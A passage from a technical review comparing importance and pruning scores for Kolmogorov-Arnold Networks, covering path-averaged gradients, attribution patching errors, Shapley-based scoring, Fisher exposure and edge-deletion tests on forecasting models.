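KAN curves are smooth, while these functions have corners. But the same errors can still occur, for example when a node's value falls on a flat part of the next curve.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

The natural repair is to measure the slope at many points between zero and the actual activation and take the average. For a single component, this recovers the effect of zero ablation exactly:

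$$F(a)-F(0)=a\int_0^1F'(ta)\,dt.$$

In the overshoot example, the slope is 0 for most of the path and 1 for the last hundredth, so the result is 0.01. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1. But computing this separately for each component would be pointless, because setting the component to zero takes a single forward pass.

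Integrated gradients saves work by moving all the inputs together from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values. It multiplies each input's change by its average gradient along the way. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this method to hidden units and called the result conductance. For a unit $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

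where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends. Activation times gradient has no such property.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals integrated gradients taken along the hidden layer's path. Ordinary gradient software can therefore compute it by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation and summing the products.

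The idea is still in use. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common method for finding circuits in language models. The method averages gradients between two contrasting inputs, because the gradient at one of them can be close to zero even when a connection matters.

Conductance gives the right answer in both toy examples because the unit is the only one in its layer. In a larger network, the other units also change along the path, so the score measures a unit's contribution when they all change together, not the effect of removing only that unit.

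### How well the estimates match removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores against the effect of removing filters from two networks, an image classifier and a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. They zeroed one filter (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern) at a time and measured the change in the network's score for a label. In both networks, activation times gradient predicted these changes better than conductance did. Activation alone barely predicted them, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.19.

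They consider the advantage of activation times gradient an artefact, because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient in one large step. But predicting the effect of removing a single filter requires this resemblance. Conductance was better for choosing filters from which to train a simple classifier. With five filters, average accuracy was 69 per cent with conductance and 57 per cent with activation times gradient.

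More recent tests cover other kinds of networks. *FlyHack* (2026) scores the connections of a vision model wired like a fly's brain and compares the scores with the effect of zeroing each connection. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, using activation patching, which replaces activations with ones recorded on a different input. Attribution patching estimates the effect to first order by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

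| Network | Intervention | First-order estimate | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Dhamdhere and colleagues) | Zero | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Review classifier (Dhamdhere and colleagues) | Zero | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Fly vision model, two behaviours (*FlyHack*) | Zero | 0.90 and 0.89 | 0.78 and 0.61 |
| GR00T N1.7 (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*) | Patching | 0.97 | – |
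| π0.5 (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*) | Patching | 0.10 | – |

The first two rows are Pearson correlations, and the others are Spearman. In all the zeroing tests, the single gradient did better than the path average. The path in *FlyHack* scales all the connections up from zero together, so, like conductance, it doesn't match the effect of removing one at a time.

The failure on π0.5 shows that a good result on one network may not hold for a similar one. For most of the input changes tested, the estimate followed the real effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones.

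The replacement value also matters. *FlyHack* compared its path score for zeroing with the effect of replacing connections by their averages on held-out data. The Spearman correlations fell from 0.78 to 0.12 and from 0.61 to 0.01. The score still found 44 per cent of the 20 most important connections, compared with 47 per cent for zeroing. The order of the many less important connections changed far more than the membership of the top 20.

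Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset 10 per cent of a layer's neurons to their values on a black image and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for path integration and 457.3 for a single gradient, although path integration took about 40 times as long. They warn that the two methods may not perform this similarly elsewhere, because a single gradient can saturate.

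In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in language models by up to 2 in either direction and measured how the probability of the correct word changed. Across seven models, the sizes of the measured slopes and the computed gradients had an average correlation of 0.96, but the average correlation was −0.43 when signs were included.

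The sign problem is probably less serious than it looks. For small changes, the slope of a smooth function has to match its gradient. Multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation raised the correlation to nearly 1 in three of the models, as one would expect if a positive shift meant moving away from zero. The sign does not affect $I$, which uses absolute values. However, small shifts are an easier test than removal.

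In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied where the larger errors come from in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For a change $\delta$ in a component's activation, the main error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\!\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output, which depend on all the later layers. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to these derivatives, with a correlation of 0.04, and using it as a correction made the estimates worse.

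Layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's running total, was also suspected of making attribution patching inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing it from the small language model GPT-2 did not make the method more accurate.

Zhang and Wang compute the main error term directly, which takes about three times as long as one backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a warning score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the term corrects the estimate, and splitting a large change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In the overshoot and saturation examples, several steps would help but a single-step correction would not, because both functions are made of straight pieces and have no curvature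 at the starting point.

A few exact measurements can also make the approximate scores more accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in one GPT-2 example. Errors also tended to have the same sign within a prompt and to recur for the same component across prompts. In a fact-completion task, corrections learned from some prompts reduced the error in components' average effects on other prompts by 75 to 79 per cent. For a KAN, this suggests zeroing a sample of edges and measuring the effect on a small dataset before relying on $I$ for the rest.

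### When the data changes

All these scores depend on the dataset used to compute them. The standard KAN software makes this easy to overlook. It computes importance from the activations stored during the most recent run, so running the same network on different inputs changes its scores. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters and proposed an alternative called ShapKAN in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*.

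ShapKAN scores nodes with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It switches a layer's nodes on one at a time, records how much each one adds to the network's average output, and averages each node's contribution over all possible orders. Evaluating all 32 subsets of five nodes took about 0.6 seconds. For layers of eight or more nodes, ShapKAN samples random orders instead.

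Fan, Wang and colleagues trained KANs with five hidden nodes on inputs between −1 and 1, then scored the nodes on the full range and on each half. For the function $x_1x_2$, the average scores in per cent were:

| Inputs used for scoring | Standard score, nodes 1 to 5 | ShapKAN, nodes 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 19, 45, 23, 4, 9 | 27, 49, 14, 1, 9 |
| −1 to 0 | 56, 28, 27, 6, 15 | 21, 55, 14, 2, 9 |
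| 0 to 1 | 48, 34, 33, 6, 14 | 23, 55, 13, 1, 8 |

The standard score ranks node 2 first on the full range but node 1 first on either half. ShapKAN gives the same order on all three ranges. Some rows of standard scores add up to well over 100, so the rankings are safer to compare than the values. Across the four functions tested, changing the input range changed the top node for three functions under the standard score and for none under ShapKAN. The lower ranks were less stable. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$, one node's ShapKAN score fell from 15 per cent on the full range to 3 per cent on the negative half.

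Some of this stability may come from constant offsets in the edges' outputs. These networks have one hidden layer, and their output is the sum of the nodes' contributions, so a node adds the same amount whichever other nodes are present. By the paper's definition, its Shapley value is then the average output of its outgoing edge. Positive and negative outputs cancel in that average, but a constant offset counts in full and stays the same when the data changes. A node could therefore keep a steady score because of its offset, even if the information it carries matters much more on some inputs than on others.

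An importance score can correctly rank nodes differently on different datasets. For example, a node that matters only for negative inputs should score low on positive ones. The difference becomes a problem when someone prunes a network using one dataset and then uses it on another.

Networks pruned with ShapKAN had lower test error than those pruned with the standard score, though mostly by small margins. Fan, Wang and colleagues removed equal numbers of nodes under each score and retrained the networks. For $x_1x_2$, the standard score kept nodes 2 and 3, which gave a test error of 0.00055, while ShapKAN kept nodes 1 and 2, which gave 0.00031. On the other three functions, ShapKAN's error was between 1 and 16 per cent lower. Retraining can repair some of the damage from removing the wrong nodes, so these figures probably understate the difference between the scores.

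The choice of score can also affect how a network is interpreted. Fan, Wang and colleagues scored a network trained on $x_1x_2$ using only half of the input range, pruned it to two hidden nodes and fitted a formula to what remained. After ShapKAN pruning, the formula was $x_1x_2$ plus a constant. After standard pruning, it was $-0.01x_2+0.01e^{x_1}$ plus a constant, which no longer multiplies the two inputs. They did this on a single network because fitting the formula involves human choices. On two of the other functions, both scores kept the same node and led to the same formula.

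## When the two rankings must agree and when they can part

An edge's activation range $R$ and its data-weighted importance $I$ differ by a factor that one can write down exactly. Let $a_e$ be the edge's output and $g_e=\partial\hat y/\partial a_e$ the downstream slope, both of which vary with the input. Unless the edge is constant or always outputs zero,

$$I_e=\mathbb E|a_eg_e|=s_e\,q_e\,R_e,\qquad s_e=\frac{\mathbb E|a_eg_e|}{\mathbb E|a_e|},\qquad q_e=\frac{\mathbb E|a_e|}{R_e}.$$

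Here $s_e$ is the downstream sensitivity averaged over the data, with more weight on inputs where the edge's output is large, and $q_e$ is the edge's average output size as a fraction of its range.

If the multiplier $s_eq_e$ is the same for every edge, the two rankings are identical. If it varies, two edges can swap places only when their multipliers differ by a larger factor than their ranges do. For example, if edge $e$ has three times the range of edge $f$, $R$ ranks $e$ first, and so does $I$ unless $f$'s multiplier is at least three times $e$'s. So if all the multipliers in a network are within a factor of three of each other, $R$ and $I$ can order two edges differently only if their ranges are also within a factor of three.

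The multipliers are similar to one another if the edges have similar downstream sensitivity, similar coverage of their grids and small constant offsets. The sensitivity term $s_e$ tends to vary less among edges that feed the same node, because those edges have the same slope on any given input.

Poor coverage and offsets usually affect $q_e$ in opposite directions. If the data rarely reach the part of the grid where the curve is tall, $q_e$ can fall almost to zero. An offset can raise $q_e$ without limit when the curve lies entirely above or below zero. If the curve's range includes zero and the inputs stay inside the grid, the output's magnitude is at most $R$, so $q_e$ is at most 1. Subtracting the mean output first removes the offset problem, because values in an interval of width $R$ lie, on average, at most $R/2$ from their mean.

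The two rankings can still differ when the inputs have similar coverage, because the curve's shape also matters. With inputs spread evenly over the grid, $q_e$ is 0.25 for a straight line through zero and 0.05 for a triangular spike that occupies a tenth of the grid. If the two have equal ranges and slopes, $I$ is five times as high for the line.

### Four edges that break the conditions

Four invented edges show how much the two rankings can differ. Each has a grid from −1 to 1. Unless stated otherwise, its inputs are spread evenly over the grid, and the network's output changes by 1 for each unit change in the edge's output.

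- Edge A outputs $z$, its input.
- Edge B outputs zero except for a bump of height 3 above $z=0.8$, and its inputs never exceed 0.5.
- Edge C outputs $2z$, but its downstream slope is only 0.05.
- Edge D outputs $5+0.2z$.

$R$ ranks them C, B, A, D, while $I$ ranks them D, A, C, B. The squared differences in rank are 1, 4, 4 and 9 for A to D, which gives a Spearman correlation of $1-108/60=-0.8$.

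The table compares several scores with mean ablation, measured as the average absolute change in the output.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Spearman with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| $R$ × slope | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| $R$ over visited inputs | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $R$ over visited inputs × slope | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| $I$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.8 |
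| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | – |

$I$ equals the effect of zero ablation here because the slopes are constant. It differs from mean ablation only for D, because it includes D's full offset of 5. $R$ correctly discounts D's offset but is wrong about B and C. Multiplying $R$ by the slope moves C from first place to last, and then restricting the range to visited inputs moves B below C, which gives the same order as mean ablation.

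The corrected values are exactly four times the mean-ablation values, but only because A, C and D are straight lines with evenly spread inputs. The correction is also sensitive to rare inputs. If one input in a thousand reached the top of B's bump, B's visited range would jump from 0 to 3, even though mean ablation would change the output by only 0.006 on average. Ignoring the most extreme one per cent of inputs at each end would avoid this.

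The corrected score is no longer data-free, but it needs little data. Anyone who trains a KAN could store the lowest and highest values that reach each node. Even without those records, if the inputs to a node's incoming curves stay inside their grids, the node's value lies between the sum of the curves' minima and the sum of their maxima. Any part of the next grid outside that interval can be left out when computing $R$.

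### How close trained networks come

*Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms* (2025) describes how the original KAN design encourages even coverage. At intervals during training, the algorithm takes a batch of data, sorts the values arriving at each node and places grid points at their quantiles, so that roughly equal shares of the data fall between neighbouring points. It then blends this grid with an evenly spaced one and refits the coefficients to preserve the curves. The evenly spaced part can leave some intervals with little data, and the updates stop before training ends, so the inputs can still shift afterwards.

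Without such updates, real inputs may fall outside the grid. *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) reports that the outputs of a KAN layer did not stay within the default grid of −1 to 1. In that case, $R$ is too small rather than too large. The example curve from an earlier section has $R=0.96$, but at an input of 10 its SiLU term alone would make it output 5.

Good coverage on one dataset also doesn't guarantee good coverage on another. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that data-dependent rankings can change with the range of inputs. A data-free score gives a fixed network only one ranking, whatever the inputs.

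If the input distribution is fixed, the weights can reveal a lot about coverage. In *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a KAN's weights and predict which edges a data-dependent rule would prune. The rule deletes an edge if its average activation on the training data is below 0.01. For each of three image datasets, they trained 4,000 KANs and held 500 back for testing. The predictor gave a randomly chosen kept edge a higher score than a randomly chosen pruned one more than 99 per cent of the time. A simpler predictor with no information about how the edges connect did so 95 to 96 per cent of the time.

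This is weaker evidence for $R$ than it looks. All the KANs in a test were trained on the same dataset, and the predictor had a label for each input position, so it could learn, for example, which pixels are nearly always black. It also needed data-dependent scores for 3,000 networks before it could score a new one without data. The rule it predicts is local, so its success is not evidence about downstream sensitivity.

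A simpler data-free score worked well in a small language model. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of a transformer with KAN layers and reconstructed all 884,736 edge functions. They ranked the edges by activity, a score computed from each edge's curve on its own grid without running the model, and set the lowest-ranked edges to zero. The unpruned model's prediction error was about 0.288 nats, the standard unit of error for language models.

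| Edges removed | Lowest activity | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% | error rises by less than 0.005 | – |
| 30% | error rises by less than 0.01 | – |
| 50% | error reaches 0.355 | error reaches 1.87 |

Removing a random 10 per cent did more damage than removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent. In an ordinary MLP version of the model, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons raised the error by 0.011 when they were ranked by activations and by 0.07 when they were ranked by weight size. Pruning the same share of KAN edges raised it by 0.008. Comparing the KAN and MLP results doesn't isolate the value of data, because the networks and the kinds of component differ. But the KAN result is good evidence that a data-free score can find edges that are safe to remove, at least in a model trained on a narrow collection of short conversations.

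Local and gradient-based scores may generally agree best at the low end of the ranking. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) compared the product of activation and gradient with each factor alone in an image classifier trained to recognise birds. Across all neurons, the product rose with both factors. Among the tenth of neurons with the lowest products, it followed activation much more closely than gradient. This makes sense because a neuron with a very small output needs an unusually steep gradient to matter, while one with a large output can matter a lot or not at all.

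Offsets are harder to judge, since few studies report them. Indirect evidence comes from how much a ranking depends on the replacement value. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2-small on sentences that the model completes with one of two names. As a reference, they used the damage from replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. Zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.59 with this reference, and mean ablation had 0.83. Offsets probably don't explain the whole difference, because zeros can also put later layers into unfamiliar states. Still, a score that estimates the effect of zeroing, as $I$ does, could misplace many components in such a model.

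### From output change to prediction error

So far the comparison has been with changes in the network's output. Deletion tests usually measure changes in prediction error, and these can come in a different order. Let $r=\hat y-y$ be the network's error on an example before removal, and let $d$ be the change in its output. Squared error goes from $r^2$ to $(r+d)^2$, so the average damage is

$$\Delta=2\,\mathbb E[rd]+\mathbb E[d^2].$$

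The term $2\,\mathbb E[rd]$ is negative when removal tends to correct the network's existing errors, which is how deleting an edge can improve a forecast. In a well-trained network it should be small. To see why, write the edge's output as $a_e=\sum_i\theta_ib_i(z)$, where the $b_i$ are its bumps and the SiLU curve and the $\theta_i$ are their multipliers. To first order, zeroing the edge changes the output by $d\approx-\sum_i\theta_i\,g_eb_i$, so

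$$2\,\mathbb E[rd]\approx-\sum_i\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[r^2]}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

At a minimum of the training error, every derivative on the right is zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, describes classical methods that likewise assume a fully trained network, drop the gradient term and rank weights by what remains. In practice the gradient term is not exactly zero, because training stops early, includes penalties and uses different data from the test. Dropping it leaves $\mathbb E[d^2]$, the average squared change.

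$I$ estimates the average of $|d|$ instead. This is a reasonable guide when the changes are small. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* (2023) argues that keeping the change in a network's function small also keeps the change in its loss small, and does so without labels. The formula supports this, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\Delta|\le 2\sqrt{\mathbb E[r^2]\,\mathbb E[d^2]}+\mathbb E[d^2].$$

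But the argument holds only for the bottom of a ranking. Edges that change the output substantially can do very different amounts of damage, even when they have the same average $|d|$.

**Rare, large changes.** Suppose that removing edge X changes the output by 0.1 in one direction or the other on every input, while removing edge Y changes it by 5 on one input in a hundred and by nothing on the rest. If all slopes are 1 and the curves just span these values, the scores are:

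| | $R$ | $I$ | $\mathbb E[d^2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge X | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Edge Y | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

$I$ ranks X above Y, but removing Y does 25 times as much damage. $R$ ranks them correctly because it depends only on the extremes. However, it would give Y the same score if Y reached its peak on only one input in a million, and removing Y would then do negligible damage.

**Removing edges together.** If the changes from separate edges simply add up, the damage from removing a set $S$ is

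$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{e\in S}d_e\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{e\in S}\mathbb E[d_e^2]+\sum_{e\ne f}\mathbb E[d_ed_f].$$

Suppose ten edges each change the output by 0.1, and damage is the square of the change. Removing one edge does 0.01 of damage, so the ten single removals add up to 0.1. If the edges always change the output in the same direction, removing all ten together changes it by 1 and does 1.0 of damage, ten times as much. If half of them change it in the opposite direction from the other half, the changes cancel and removing all ten does no damage. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* points out that methods which remove many weights in one step assume such correlations are negligible.

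Neither $R$ nor $I$ contains the cross terms. A score can therefore do well in a deletion test partly because its top edges happen to work in the same direction, as they might if they read the same input. Comparing the damage from deleting the group with the sum of the damages from deleting each edge alone would reveal this.

**Cancellation across outputs.** Opposite effects on different time steps can cancel in Mysore's $I$, which uses the summed gradient, but not in squared error, which treats each step separately. In a 96-step forecast, removing one edge might raise half of the steps by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2. The summed change is zero, so $I$ is zero, but the mean squared change is 0.04. Removing a second edge might raise every step by 0.01, giving a summed change of 0.96 and a mean squared change of 0.0001. $I$ ranks the second edge much higher, although removing the first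 causes 400 times the mean squared change.

This is a plausible problem in forecasting. An edge that deepens a daily cycle raises the forecast at some hours and lowers it at others. Computing a separate gradient for each step would solve the problem but take 96 backward passes. A cheaper repair is to give each step a random sign before summing. The expected square of the result is then exactly the sum of the squared step-by-step effects, because the cross terms average to zero:

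$$\mathbb E_v\Big[\Big(\sum_h v_h\,a_eg_{e,h}\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_h(a_eg_{e,h})^2,\qquad v_h=\pm1.$$

Here $g_{e,h}$ is the slope for step $h$. A few random draws per batch would probably be enough. *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning* also uses random gradients at the output, though mainly to avoid needing labels.

One can also estimate the change in error directly. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) scores a neuron by the squared change in loss from removing it, and finds that even a first-order estimate agrees well with the true value. $I$ was designed to describe contributions to the forecast, so it can predict error poorly. These gaps may help explain why $R$ picked more damaging edges than $I$ on Mysore's weather data, which the next section examines.

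### Combining coverage and sensitivity

In the four-edge example, coverage and downstream sensitivity were separate corrections. Tavory and Feder (2026), in *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons*, combine them in a single quantity for each bump on an edge, which they call effective exposure:

$$\rho_i=\mathbb E\big[w\,g_e^2\;\mathbf 1\{b_i(z_e)\ne0\}\big].$$

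The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the edge's input lands where bump $i$ is non-zero, and 0 otherwise. The factor $w$ depends on the assumed noise in the observations and is constant for Gaussian noise of fixed size. In that case, exposure is proportional to the average squared downstream slope, counting only the inputs that reach the bump. It is zero if no data reach the bump or if the slope is zero for all the data that do.

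Their question is which changes to a network's parameters are statistically invisible. Suppose the network's output is the centre of a bell curve of possible observations. A parameter change is invisible if, to first order, it leaves that bell curve where it was on every input the task supplies. The Fisher information matrix records how visible each small change is. For the coefficients of one edge, its entries are

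$$F_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[w\,g_e^2\,b_i(z_e)\,b_j(z_e)\big].$$

Tavory and Feder prove that, under two conditions, the invisible directions on an edge are exactly the changes confined to coefficients with zero exposure. First, on each stretch of the grid, no bump may be a combination of the others. Second, the data that reach the edge and affect the output must take enough different values to distinguish the bumps. If nine bumps receive only six distinct input values, all nine can have positive exposure, yet at least three independent combinations of coefficients remain invisible.

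The coefficients don't appear in the formula for $F$. In a single-layer KAN with Gaussian noise, they don't affect it at all, so a coefficient of zero can be just as visible as a large one. Tavory and Feder conclude that small coefficients alone are not evidence that an edge is simple.

It doesn't follow that deleting a small coefficient does harm. If a bump's coefficient is already zero, deleting the bump leaves the output exactly as it was. What deletion loses is the network's ability to use that bump later. The damage to the current network depends on both quantities. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the first-order squared effect of zeroing a whole edge is

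$$\mathbb E[(a_eg_e)^2]=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}\theta_i\theta_jF_{ij}.$$

The left side is the squared counterpart of $I$. For a single bump, the right side becomes $\sigma^2\theta_i^2F_{ii}$, the squared coefficient times its visibility. If edges A and D from the example shared a grid, they would have the same exposures, because both have evenly spread inputs and a slope of 1. Their importance differs only because their coefficients differ, so exposure can't replace a score such as $R$ or $I$.

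Tavory and Feder illustrate the theory by simulating an edge with 16 bumps. In each of 24 runs, they drew 40,000 inputs, with more near the low end of the grid, and set a downstream slope that varied with the input. They generated targets from random coefficients, fitted the edge to them, and compared each bump's curvature, $F_{ii}$, with its exposure and the size of its fitted coefficient. The partial correlation between curvature and exposure, controlling for coefficient size, was 0.75. The partial correlation between curvature and coefficient size, controlling for exposure, was 0.01 ± 0.10.

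Both results follow largely from the set-up. Curvature and exposure share most of their formula, and the true coefficients were drawn at random, unrelated to either. In a trained KAN, coefficients might well be related to exposure, for instance if a penalty shrinks the ones that the data never reach. The simulation confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how often coefficient size misleads in practice.

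A second test measured the rank of the Fisher matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes alter the predictions. The results were the same in all 24 runs.

| Part of the network | Intervention | Visible directions |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights and biases of five ReLU neurons | None | 25 of 25 |
| | One active weight set to zero | 25 of 25 |
| | One neuron made inactive on all inputs | 20 of 25 |
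| One KAN edge | None | 16 of 16 |
| | One exposed coefficient set to zero | 16 of 16 |
| | One bump made unreachable | 15 of 16 |

Each ReLU neuron has four incoming weights and a bias, so making a neuron inactive removes five directions. Setting a single number to zero removes no directions in either kind of network.

These tests concern small changes around a fixed network. Tavory and Feder study coefficients, not activation ranges, and don't claim that exposure improves pruning. They also assume a fixed grid and no separate trainable multiplier on the spline. The original KAN has such a multiplier, and doubling it while halving all the coefficients changes the coefficients' size but not the curve or $R$.

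For pruning, it matters a lot why a bump has zero exposure. If no input reaches it, as with B's bump, deleting it leaves the network's output unchanged on all the data, whatever its coefficient. If inputs do reach the bump but the downstream path is flat there, deleting it can still do damage, as in the saturation example from the previous section. Tavory and Feder therefore recommend directly deleting only the unreached bumps and recomputing the exposures after each deletion, since a deletion that changes the function can also change the slopes that earlier edges depend on.

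## The direct comparison on forecasting networks

Mysore ranked the edges of several forecasting networks by $R$ and by $I$, deleted the top edges under each ranking and measured how much the forecasts worsened. On weather data, deleting the edges with the highest $R$ did at least 20 times as much damage as deleting those with the highest $I$. Mysore concludes that, in KANs built from B-splines, an edge's learned capacity is a faithful sign of its importance. This would be surprising, because Mysore deleted edges by setting them to zero, and $I$ uses data and gradients to estimate the effect of doing so, while $R$ uses neither. But Mysore seems to have computed $I$ for only 200 of about 84,000 edges, which may not have included the most damaging ones.

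### The network and its gate

For most datasets, the network reads the last 336 values of a series and predicts the next 96. It processes each series separately, using the same weights. After standardising the values, it separates a slow trend (a moving average over 25 steps) from the residual and sends each to its own branch. Each branch cuts its input into 41 overlapping patches of 16 values, turns each patch into 32 numbers, and feeds the resulting 1,312 numbers into a KAN with two hidden layers of 64 nodes each. The first layer of each KAN therefore has 1,312 × 64 = 83,968 edges.

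Most of this design comes from an earlier model without a gate. Mysore (2026), in *DecompKAN*, found that replacing the KAN with linear layers raised the error by 2.5 per cent on weather data but lowered it by 2.8 per cent on ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The later model lets training decide how much to use the KAN:

$$\hat y(x)=f_{\text{lin}}(x)+g(x)\,f_{\text{KAN}}(x),$$

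where $f_{\text{lin}}$ is the linear forecast and $g$ is the learned gate. A penalty during training pushes the gate towards zero. Without the penalty, the gate averaged about 0.7 on the three real datasets Mysore tried, including ETTh1, where the KAN adds very little.

Mysore also tested the gate on artificial signals, including a sine wave, which a linear model can forecast. The threshold signal follows different rules depending on its own recent values, and the regime-switching signal alternates between patterns. In the table, the relative size is the average size of the gated KAN output divided by the size of the whole forecast. The last column is the rise in mean squared error from removing the KAN.

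| Signal | Penalty | Average gate | Relative size of KAN output | Rise in error without KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Sine wave | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.0004 |
| Threshold | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.0004 |
| Regime-switching | 0 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.143 |
| Regime-switching | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| Regime-switching | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

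The penalty works as intended on the sine wave, where the gate closes and accuracy stays the same. But the average gate value is a poor measure of how much the forecast depends on the KAN. On the regime-switching signal with the strongest penalty, the gate averages 0.00 to two decimal places, yet removing the KAN raises the error from 0.019 to 0.032. One likely reason is that the network can make the gate ten times smaller and the KAN's outputs ten times larger without changing the forecast, and a penalty on the gate encourages this.

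The relative size avoids that problem, but it can be large even when removing the component barely changes the error. On the threshold signal, the KAN's output is about half as large as the forecast, yet removing it adds only 0.0004 to an error of 0.951.

On the real datasets, the gate averaged 0.046 for Weather, 0.022 for ETTh1 and 0.144 for Solar. The relative sizes varied much more, at 0.38, 0.004 and 0.71 respectively. Deleting edges can therefore be informative on Weather and Solar, but hardly at all on ETTh1.

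### Deleting the edges with the widest ranges

Mysore's main deletion test uses $R$ alone. It sets all the weights of chosen first-layer edges in the residual branch to zero and measures the change in mean squared error on test data. The random control averages 50 selections.

Weather has 21 meteorological variables, and Solar has 137 series of solar-power output. ETTm2 has seven variables recorded every 15 minutes at an electricity transformer, and PPG has 15 channels from sensors worn on the chest and wrist. The table shows error changes in millionths. The last column shows the result for the widest edges, averaged over three networks trained from different random starting points.

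| Dataset | Edges deleted | Widest | Random | Narrowest | Widest, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50 | 220 | −1 ± 5 | 0 | 180 |
| Solar | 50 | 144 | 6 | under 1 | 140 |
| ETTm2 | 50 | 20 | 0 | under 1 | 33 |
| PPG | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | not significant |

Removing the widest edges did more damage than removing random ones in every row, and on Weather, Solar and ETTm2 the difference was consistent across the three networks. For Weather, the average is 180, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 210. On PPG, the apparent effect in one network was not statistically significant ($p > 0.3$). Three networks are too few to show how much the result varies between training runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one on Weather.

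The effects are nevertheless small. The error on Weather is about 0.15, so deleting the top 50 edges raises it by about 0.15 per cent. The increase is small partly because 50 edges are only 0.06 per cent of the layer.

Random edges are also an easy control to beat in the first layer. In the ungated model trained on Weather, Mysore found an average range of about 0.09 in that layer, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 in the later ones, and concluded that most first-layer edges had learned functions close to zero, so a random selection would consist mostly of such edges. Alves and Vicente classed only 0.4 per cent of the edges in their language model as inactive, so beating random deletion there was probably harder.

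It is harder to tell whether $R$ orders the wider edges correctly among themselves, but Mysore's figures for larger deletions help. They express the damage as a share of the damage from removing the KANs in both branches entirely, which raises the error by 6.9 per cent on Weather and 49.7 per cent on Solar.

| Widest edges deleted | Weather | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
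| 500 | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 2,500 | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 35.0% | 7.8% |

On Weather, the first 50 edges add 2.1 percentage points, while those ranked 2,501 to 5,000 add 5.8 points, or about 0.12 points per 50 edges. The average damage per edge is therefore about 18 times as large in the first group, so $R$ sorts edges usefully even within the top 6 per cent of the layer.

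The ordering is much weaker on Solar. The same calculation gives about 0.07 points for every 50 edges between ranks 2,501 and 5,000, compared with 0.16 (before rounding) for the first 50. Solar is the dataset where the KAN matters most, so the weak result can't be due to a closed gate. These comparisons are rough because edges deleted together can strengthen or cancel one another's effects.

Among the top edges in the Weather ranking, the order seems to matter little. The average damage per edge is 2.8 millionths for the top 5, 4.4 for the top 10, 4.5 for the top 20 and 4.4 for the top 50. If the ranking were perfect and the edges had independent effects, this average would fall steadily as more edges were included. Either $R$ does not order these edges well or their effects reinforce one another. Reinforcement is plausible because the three widest edges all take input from the most recent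 patch, and two of them use the same number from it.

### Deletion after randomising the weights

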